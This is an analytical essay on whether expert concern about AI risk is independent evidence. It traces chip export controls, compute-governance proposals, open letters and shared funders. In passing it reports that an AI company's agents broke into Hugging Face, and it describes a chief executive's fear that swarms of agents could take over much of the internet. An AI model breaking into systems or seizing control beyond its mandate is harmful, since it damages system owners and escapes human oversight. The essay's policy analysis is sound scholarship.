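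It is less certain that the controls would have taken the same form. In its first term, the Trump administration mostly targeted named companies. The 2022 rules instead set technical thresholds for AI chips and applied them to a whole country, which required people who understood both the chips and the law.

The second Trump administration gives a rough idea of what happens without these specialists. It closed the National Security Council directorate that had played a key role in designing the controls, and the export bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on control policy and licenses. A former official compared the result to running a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". Controls that earlier officials had defended as essential to security then became negotiable. The president's priorities had changed along with the staff, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests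 that the specialists mattered. Without them, the United States would probably have kept restricting Chinese chipmakers, perhaps company by company, but a China-wide ban on AI chip exports as early as October 2022 seems unlikely.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to follow the American lead, but only after months of reluctance, so their agreement is little evidence that other governments had reached the same view independently. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, says Japan's main motive was to stop China from developing AI for military use, but adds that "it is obvious that we are following American footsteps". He says Japan could accept losing sales but not a conflict with the United States.

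### Strategic advantage and loss of control

The analysts concluded that advanced AI will matter greatly to the balance of power and that chips are the best way to control who has it. They had published the case for controlling chips by 2020, and the government acted on it weeks before the release of ChatGPT and months before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm. So the analysts weren't following the two scientists, and they weren't reacting to ChatGPT as the scientists were.

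Their first conclusion overlaps with the scientists' warnings less than it seems to. AI can justify export controls just by helping an army aim missiles, break codes or plan supplies, even if it never surpasses people at most tasks or resists correction. Concern about supercomputers led to export controls in 2015, though nobody feared that the machines would soon take over.

Some people close to the policy doubt even the military motive. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, calls it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the real aim is economic competition. If Ball is right, the controls are even weaker evidence of what the officials who wrote them believed AI could become.

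Matheny or others may have privately feared losing control of AI and chosen arguments that would persuade a government worried about China. If so, part of the national-security route rests on the same concern as the existential-risk route, and counting both would count one source twice. If they had no such fear, they came to support chip controls independently of the rationalists, but because of a different danger. Either way, the 2022 controls add almost nothing to the evidence that people could lose control of AI.

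The policy's stated goal also suggests that it was not motivated by that fear. Sullivan wanted the United States to develop the technology faster than its rivals, and in 2025 he still described frontier AI as a source of "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. A lead could also give a country time to make AI safe, but Sullivan did not give that reason in 2022.

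## Limits on computing power: one instrument, several aims

Controls on computing power are the policy on which the three groups most visibly overlap. The measures range from tracking where AI chips go, through licensing their sale or use, to capping the computation anyone may use to train a model. Sullivan wanted to restrict chips to keep the United States ahead, whereas MIRI wants to restrict them so that nobody can build superintelligence. Bengio has co-written a long academic study of how governments could govern AI through chips. Hinton has no such proposal of his own, so the evidence that the pioneers share this policy comes mostly from Bengio.

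### Why chips attract regulators

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare what a developer needs to build AI: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. They argue that compute is the easiest of these to regulate, for four reasons.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. An eight-chip Nvidia server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and local authorities have to approve them. But an inspector outside can't easily tell an AI data centre from one that hosts websites.

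Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it by disconnecting it, and two users can't use the same processing power at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but nobody has a comparable unit for a researcher's talent. Very few firms make the best chips. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and both depend on ASML's machines. In 2022, AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regulator could control them without restricting phones and games consoles.

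Sastry and colleagues also explain how this control could weaken. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Developers might learn to train models across many scattered, ordinary machines. Once somebody publishes or steals a trained model's weights, others can run the model without the cluster that produced it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that limits on computation may affect when a dangerous ability becomes widely available more than whether it does.

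The 19 authors came from 15 institutions:

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sastry, Brundage, O'Keefe (also Institute for Law & AI), Ngo, Shoker |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Heim, Anderljung, Hazell (also Oxford Internet Institute), Bluemke |
| University of Cambridge | Belfield (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), Avin (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk), Coyle (Bennett Institute), Weller |
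| Universities of Toronto and Montreal | Hadfield (also Vector Institute), Bengio (also Mila) |
| Elsewhere | Pilz (Georgetown University), Egan (Harvard Kennedy School), Trager (AI Governance Institute, Oxford), Gor (ILINA Program) |

The nineteen people listed wrote one paper together, so the list counts as one report rather than nineteen. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, and the authors "vary significantly" in which of the policies they consider desirable, if any. The names are in approximate order of contribution, and Bengio's is eighteenth. His name is evidence that he thought the idea worth exploring, but not that he worked it out for himself.

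### Checking where a chip is

Any rule about who may have chips depends on knowing where they are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines a check based on timing. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves which chip replied, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so after a round trip of *t* milliseconds

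distance ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. Responses to several servers narrow the area further.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so a chip may appear farther away than it is but never nearer, unless someone extracts its secret key. Slow connections also delay replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore suggests running the timing check continuously and following up suspicious results with video or a visit. It notes that the check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

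Visits have their own weaknesses. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced equipment that had already gone to China with non-working replica servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Such replicas can pass a quick look even though they can't cryptographically sign a message. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

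The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) required each chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose among several kinds of check, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a LessWrong post. One option is "periodic" audits, which an importer might anticipate.

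The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

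By early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed. The final text had not yet appeared.

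### The same measure for different ends

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, wants America to win the AI race. He says in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority". He judges chip controls by whether America's lead grows.

Location checks could also help America sell more chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) suggests that officials could relax other controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries if they could detect smuggling.

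Others want to gain time for safety research. Sastry and colleagues discuss, without endorsing, a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price and control their release, much as a central bank controls the money supply. Officials might review the evidence every six months. If AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might release only half of the chips buyers had ordered and hold the rest for at least another six months. The reserve would be expensive, its stock would lose value as newer chips appeared, and its managers would have extraordinary power over an industry.

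Another use is to verify treaties. Avellar and Grunewald write mainly for American export officials, but they add that the same methods could be used to monitor future international agreements on AI, and that export enforcement is a chance to test those methods. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which inspectors track from the mine to the enrichment plant. Chips could have a similar chain of records from the factory to the data centre, although, unlike uranium, they emit no radiation that border guards could detect.

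David Krueger takes the argument furthest. In 2026 Bengio's former student, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that superintelligence was about five years away unless governments acted. He said the main American argument against stopping, that China would build it anyway, is false. He said one simple way to stop everybody is to eliminate advanced AI chips and the plants that make them, which the concentrated supply chain makes possible. He thought this would be worth the cost if necessary, though there may be cheaper methods.

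Krueger, like Khan and Flynn, starts from the fact that a few companies in a few countries control the best chips. Khan and Flynn used it to argue that democracies should control what China does with advanced chips, while Krueger uses it to argue that nobody should have them. This concentration means that a halt might be feasible, but it isn't a reason to prefer either aim. Krueger's case for wanting a halt depends on his claims that nobody can control a superintelligence and that one may arrive soon.

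Campaigners' public arguments are also a poor guide to their aims. The Center for AI Safety is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, yet the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the Chip Security Act with arguments about smuggling and the Chinese military. The fund may sincerely believe those arguments, but its support is not a separate national-security judgment, because it comes from people who already feared extinction for other reasons.

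### Whether to cap American training runs

The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act requires trackers only on chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. Suppose an amendment also required them in American data centres and capped every training run at 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

At full rated speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster of 20,000 performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ and would reach the cap in 14 hours. It would take about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 order by President Biden required companies to notify the government. Real training is slower than this, but the amendment would still end training at the scale of the leading companies.

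Banks would almost certainly vote against the cap, since his stated aim is "continued American AI dominance". MIRI and Krueger would welcome it but want it to bind China too. Someone buying time for safety research might prefer a higher limit with a review date, and a treaty negotiator might hold back the American cap to trade for a Chinese one. Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, whose terms would have bound American companies first, so he is unlikely to share Banks's objection in principle, though he might not accept a limit as low as MIRI's. All of these people could support trackers on exported chips, so a vote on trackers would not show how much they disagree about the cap.

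They would also disagree about who runs the checks. Catching smugglers only requires American officials to trust the results. If the checks were used to verify a treaty, China would have to trust the results too, which probably means letting foreign inspectors check American data centres. Both sides would also need to know what the chips were computing, which a location check doesn't show.

Using export controls to stay ahead of China could also make the other aims harder to achieve. The controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, fewer chips will come from the factories that a reserve, a treaty or a halt would depend on. Sastry and colleagues cite critics who thought, for this reason, that the United States had imposed its 2022 controls too early, and others who reply that China was already seeking independence in chipmaking.

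### Who took the idea from whom

The idea of slowing AI by controlling chip factories predates both the American export rules and the think-tank papers behind them. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, dates from about 2012, with later updates. Branwen notes that about twenty companies could make chips at 130 nanometres but only five at 22 or 20 nanometres, and argues that rising factory costs would keep the industry concentrated. He concludes that global regulation of those factories could slow progress, and mentions an informal 2009 proposal by someone called Berglas.

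Branwen's purpose was different again, because the subject was brain emulation, or copying the workings of a human brain into software. Emulation was likely to need enormous computing power, so slower chip progress would make it more likely that AI designed from scratch would arrive first. Branwen examined whether a policy of slowing chip progress would work but declined to argue that anyone should adopt it.

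Branwen was well known among rationalists, so they had access to the basic idea years before MIRI took the technical detail of its treaty from security analysts. But that access does not show that MIRI adopted the idea early, and MIRI spent most of the following decade on technical research.

Among policy researchers, Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as one of the first to highlight the role of compute. Khan and Flynn followed in April 2020, by which time Flynn had worked at the AI governance centre within Bostrom's institute. In January 2021, Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* developed the plan further. Khan thanked Flynn and cited a paper on strategic assets by Jeffrey Ding and the governance centre's founder, Allan Dafoe.

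The centre later became independent as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where four of the 2024 paper's authors worked. That paper cites Khan and Flynn, and its acknowledgements thank Flynn and Dafoe for comments, along with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing supporter of work on existential risk. It cites an earlier report that Grunewald co-wrote for the idea of a chip registry. Heim, the 2024 paper's second author, later became one of the main sources for MIRI's treaty paper. So the idea of limiting computing power passed from an institute devoted to existential risk into security think tanks, and then back to the rationalists in a more technical form.

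Each group still adapted it to its own aims. Khan defines a good "chokepoint" as something tangible, hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that is difficult to write down, and made by few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues also want something physical with few suppliers, but they add that regulators must be able to detect and measure it. A government can deny a rival chips without measuring anyone's training runs, but it needs to measure them if it wants to supervise AI developers, including its own.

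### A practical chokepoint or a shared network?

The overlap could have arisen because chips are the most practical point of control, so anyone looking for one would choose them, or because one research network promoted the idea to everyone else.

Some governments seem to have found the chokepoint without the network's help. China was subsidising its chip industry by $15 billion a year, according to a 2018 estimate that Khan cites, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Its government had good reason to notice that weakness itself and no reason to take advice from Oxford, though the subsidies also make commercial sense. The Trump administration didn't need a theory of AI either when it tried to cut off Huawei's supply of semiconductors, a campaign that Bown (2021) describes in *The Missing Chips*.

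Evidence from other commentators is weaker. Defense Priorities quotes the technology writer Steve Blank comparing control of chipmaking with control of oil in the last century. Blank published the comparison in June 2020, two months after Khan and Flynn's paper and weeks after the new Huawei rule, so the date can't show where the idea came from. The date of ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank's report urging allied governments to coordinate their controls, can't show where its ideas came from either.

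These outsiders found that a country can hurt a rival by withholding chips. None of them proposed a chip registry, checks on what a data centre is computing, or a ceiling on training runs. Those ideas circulated among a small group of researchers who cited, thanked and often employed one another. The supply chain therefore explains why so many people think chips can be controlled, and the network of researchers largely explains why several of those people propose the same tools for controlling AI development.

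Internal documents with known dates would test this division. If Commerce Department papers from before 2019 discussed using chips to limit AI training, the network would matter less than it appears to. It would matter more if the officials who wrote the 2022 rules had considered other ways to restrict China's AI and chosen chips only after reading CSET's work. Another test is whether governments and researchers with no ties to the network propose compute limits when they set out to regulate AI, or prefer rules about how companies use it. Their choice would be most informative if they had considered the alternatives before reading the existing literature.

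Even if the groups arrived at the policy separately, they would share a weakness, because every version depends on the assumption that the most capable AI will keep needing huge numbers of chips from a handful of factories. If better algorithms or new Chinese factories end that dependence, the export ban, the reserve, the treaty and the halt will all become harder to enforce. The models of group selection similarly failed together because they shared assumptions.

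## Joint statements and open letters, 2023 to 2026

The most visible evidence that experts agree about AI risk is a series of public documents with long lists of signers. The value of each list as evidence depends on who started the document, whom the organisers invited and what the signers had to accept, though readers can easily mistake the list for a count of separate judgments.

### Twenty-two words

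The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known joint statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its signers agreed in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers who worked in AI, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

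David Krueger told Canada's parliament that he had initiated the statement. He already had ties to its two most famous signers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Krueger learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and concluded that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades. When he joined Bengio's laboratory, he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to fear extinction, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. He spent years arguing with Bengio, so the statement doesn't show that the three men reached the same conclusion independently.

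The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. People who received it later may well have known who had already agreed, and a famous name makes signing safer and more attractive. Nobody has published how many people saw the text and declined, so we can't tell what share of those invited the 350 signatories represent.

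Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could sign it together. He said a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". Brevity makes sense for an organiser, but it also makes a signature less informative about the signer's views. Someone who expects extinction within ten years could sign this statement, and so could someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and wants a few more people working on the problem. A signer might be thinking of an AI that escapes control, or of terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

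The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, then explained that he didn't believe AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he called AI a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and said he had thought that was what the statement meant. The statement compares priorities, so a person can rank AI beside nuclear war as a priority without thinking the two equally likely to kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety blurred this distinction in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described the extinction risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

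### What a signature is evidence of

The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that the signers were willing to endorse the sentence in public. But the signatures do not show how the signers came to hold the view, how strongly they held it, or whether they held it before they were invited to sign. The list does not distinguish people who signed after years of thought from people who signed because Hinton had.

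Suppose organisers send a similar sentence to 100 experts. Thirty think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, 40 put the chance at about 1%, and 30 consider it negligible. If 90% of the first group sign, 60% of the second and 10% of the third, the list will have 27 + 24 + 3 = 54 names. A newspaper could accurately report that 54 experts had signed a warning about extinction, although only half of them think the chance is at least 10%. These numbers are invented, but Schneier's case shows that someone who considers the chance negligible may still sign.

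Hinton and Bengio had both spoken publicly about the danger before 30 May, so their signatures added almost nothing to what was known about their views. Eric Horvitz's signature is more interesting, because most members of the panel he organised in 2009 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion. It suggests that by 2023 he took the risk of extinction seriously enough to sign a statement that mentioned it, but it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was.

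The first 50 names on the center's page are mostly AI scientists and technology executives. They include four academics at Chinese institutions, which is some evidence that worry about extinction extends beyond a Californian subculture. They also include two specialists in disarmament and strategic weapons, but none of the officials who designed the 2022 chip controls. The statement is therefore much better evidence of agreement between AI scientists and people close to the rationalists than of agreement among all three groups.

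### Making private views public

The organisers can reply that they were trying to reveal existing opinions. On its page for the statement, the center says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. For the concern to be common knowledge, each person who holds it must know that the others share it, and that the others know this too.

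A department might have ten researchers who are all privately worried. One will speak up regardless, another once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. If the first speaks, all ten eventually do. If the first is on leave, nobody speaks, and an outsider would think nobody was worried. A joint statement avoids this problem by letting all ten come forward on the same day. Their signatures would represent opinions they already held.

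There is some evidence that the field was like this. Krueger testified that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in AI, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. But not all the best-known signers had kept their worries private. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate subcommittee that month that the technology could "go quite wrong".

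The reply also makes independence harder to establish. Private opinions leave few dated documents, so outsiders have to rely on the signers' memories or the organisers' word. Researchers who kept quiet may also have got their worry from the same book.

A successful statement also changes the pressures on later signers. In the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Once the heads of three leading laboratories had signed, their employees had much less to fear from agreeing. Later letters could therefore attract people who had been afraid to speak, but also people who were following their employer.

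### A pause, a paper and a ban

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk. Because the letter made a definite request, signing it revealed more about a person's preferred policy than signing the 22-word extinction statement did. However, most signers would not have had to stop their own work, and few of the leading laboratories' staff, who would have had to, signed it. The letter helps date Bengio's alarm, but it drew partly on the network that had supported the institute's research effort in 2015.

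The two documents had little to do with each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, signed the extinction statement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he recalls thinking that a pause "made little sense back then". He writes that models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

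*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, developed the appeal that Hinton, Bengio and others had made the previous October. Co-authors take responsibility for a whole argument, so their names are more informative than signatures under one sentence. But these were largely the same people who had backed the extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Gillian Hadfield and Anca Dragan had all signed it, and Krueger had started it. Authors from other fields, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, broadened the paper but added no new evidence about how neural networks behave.

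The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went furthest by calling for a ban. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Many of the new signatories were public figures with no background in AI, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, but neither had helped design the chip controls. We can't tell from their signatures whether they had examined the argument themselves or trusted the scientists who had. The statement is good evidence that the demand for a ban had spread across political lines, but it adds little evidence that the danger is real.

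### Employees of the AI companies

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is more likely to be new evidence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all its signers worked at companies building frontier AI. The list had 1,134 entries on the first day and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by 2 August. At least six of the first 50 signers of the extinction statement also signed this one, including Amodei. But even if all of the roughly 350 original signers had signed, about two-thirds of the names on the first day would have been new.

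The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces figures for the evening of release that compare signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

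| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign, but many may never have considered it, so their not signing doesn't show that they disagreed. The differences between companies are more informative. Nearly half of the signers come from Anthropic. Amodei has written that many people joined the company because of its reputation for responsible practices, so its employees probably held stronger views about risk before they saw any internal model.

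Many of these people could still observe things that outsiders could not. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing most of the code merged into its codebase. Researchers there and at rival companies could watch this happen in their own work. But when OpenAI disclosed, a week before the letter, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, most signers at other companies would have learned of it from the same announcement as the public. Not all the signers were researchers, either; the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes a recruiter and an account executive.

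That copy also has 267 anonymous entries, almost a quarter of the total. Some signers may have feared for their careers, even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, or they may just have wanted privacy. An anonymous signer gains no public credit, which makes the signature more likely to be sincere, but outsiders can't trace how that person came to hold the view.

The wording again allowed people with different aims to sign. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, praised its authors for choosing "pacing" over "pause" and for leaving the worst dangers unstated. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean recent hacking incidents, while signers could privately mean machines that replace humanity. The signers' published comments also varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that the companies must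 coordinate to slow. A colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to sharing the galaxy with many superintelligences.

Two signatories connect the letter to the national-security route. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, signed as an OpenAI employee. The list also includes a Ben Buchanan, described as a consultant to Anthropic, who appears to be the former official from the group behind the 2022 chip controls. If so, someone from that group had publicly endorsed concern about AI outrunning human control, a concern absent from the controls. But by then he was working with a company that had warned about it for years, so his signature can't show that the security analysts had reached that concern separately.

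### Amodei's essays and the antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September Amodei went beyond the employees' request and called for companies to slow down. He had already warned of the danger by signing both earlier documents, but he gave two new reasons for acting at once. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His reasons are new evidence about urgency from someone with access to unreleased systems, though much of what he knew about the attack came from METR's published investigation.

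Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes Musk's entire reply, which was the three words of that title. Neither response counts as a separate investigation of Amodei's case, but Altman had already reached a similar view from his own experience. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face breach had shaken him and led OpenAI to pause its training, and that he had then told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI.

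By November Amodei was proposing legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to pace AI, but uses the word to mean something much more drastic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating a long slowdown with China.

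The companies may also have had commercial reasons to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Rivals further behind may have reasons to agree as well. Suppose two companies each value the possible outcomes as follows: 4 for racing while the other slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 1 for slowing alone. Each company gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Both will therefore support a binding slowdown but refuse to slow alone.

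These preferences could come from fear of catastrophe or from a wish to spend less on computing. Price-fixing has the same structure, because each seller would like to undercut the others, but all earn more if nobody does. On 18 September, four paying users of AI chatbots made essentially this comparison in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began to take shape with the July letter and took place largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies of Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They don't object to companies slowing down individually or lobbying for regulation.

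In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs alleging an antitrust conspiracy must offer facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. The companies therefore have a legal reason to argue that each leader decided separately, and the plaintiffs have a reason to argue the opposite. If the leaders did decide separately, their convergence is more persuasive as evidence of danger. Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

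A court could decide whether the companies made an agreement without deciding how independent their beliefs were. Two executives who read the same METR report but never spoke would have no agreement in law, yet their beliefs would share a source. Two others might each become frightened by their own company's models and then illegally agree to slow down, but their fears would still be largely separate pieces of evidence.

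## Shared funders and their influence on the three routes

A funder can link people who have never met or read each other's work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for work on all three routes. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn have supported some of the same people. Open Philanthropy also gave the Future of Life Institute itself $100,000 for general costs.

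A grant might change what the recipient believes. If it does, the recipient's earlier writings should express a different view, and the new view should appear soon after the grant, with no new evidence about AI to explain it. Alternatively, the funder might choose someone who already held the view. Then the earlier writings should match the later ones, and the funder will probably mention the view among its reasons for the grant.

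Money can also give an opinion more reach by paying for staff, conferences and full-time work. We would then see many more reports and meetings after the grant, with much the same content as before. Lastly, recipients may keep quiet about a disagreement for fear of losing the next grant. This effect is the hardest to detect because it mostly consists of papers not being written. Some evidence may come from renewal conditions, or from people who criticise a funder's ideas only after they stop needing its money.

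The order of events helps to tell these effects apart:

| Recipient | First grant from Open Philanthropy | Total, at least | Evidence of the recipient's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $14.6 million | Wrote about AI's goals by 2001 |
| Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley | August 2016 | $17.5 million | Russell raised the question in 1995 |
| Bengio's group in Montreal | July 2017 | $1.6 million | Thought the danger distant in 2016, alarmed by early 2023 |
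| Georgetown's CSET | January 2019 | $101.9 million | New in 2019, chip proposals from 2020 |
| Roger Grosse | April 2022 | Not published | Taught a seminar on AI safety in autumn 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $12.5 million | Already worked on existential risk |
| RAND | April 2023 | $27 million | Its president, Jason Matheny, urged chip-equipment controls in 2020 |

### Funding people who were already worried

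MIRI had feared AI for well over a decade before Open Philanthropy supported it, and at first MIRI influenced the funder. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which it later made a priority. So when Open Philanthropy looked for professors and policy analysts to support, its idea of the danger came partly from the rationalists.

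The foundation asked four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers. The advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation judged the output to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, and MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. The foundation gave the money partly because MIRI thought catastrophe unusually likely, and it wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail.

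The next grant, of $3.75 million over three years, was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a highly regarded machine-learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results, though the foundation remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' views. The foundation gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's fear of AI is much older than these grants, and its campaign for a halt came later, so the money explains neither, though it probably let MIRI employ more people.

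Russell was also an established advocate when Open Philanthropy gave $5.56 million in August 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy explained that he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. The Future of Life Institute was already funding his research with about $340,000, and its writer Conn (2016) described him in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records an $11.96 million renewal in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

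Some of the money went to scientists from the largely sceptical 2009 Asilomar panel. Bart Selman, who co-organised it, was one of the Berkeley centre's planned collaborators. David McAllester, another member, appears with Grosse on Open Philanthropy's list of 2022 recipients, under "measuring and forecasting risks". They are the sort of people to ask whether a grant changed their beliefs. But Selman joined the centre seven years after the panel and McAllester received his grant 13 years after it. Deep learning improved enormously in between, which could itself explain any change of view. They may also have thought the research worthwhile without expecting a catastrophe.

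### Bengio and Grosse before 2023

Bengio's group received money for AI safety almost six years before he began warning about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal and the rest for two professors at McGill. Bengio had said he could usefully spend $400,000 a year on safety research, and the foundation gave him the full amount. It had found "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and its own.

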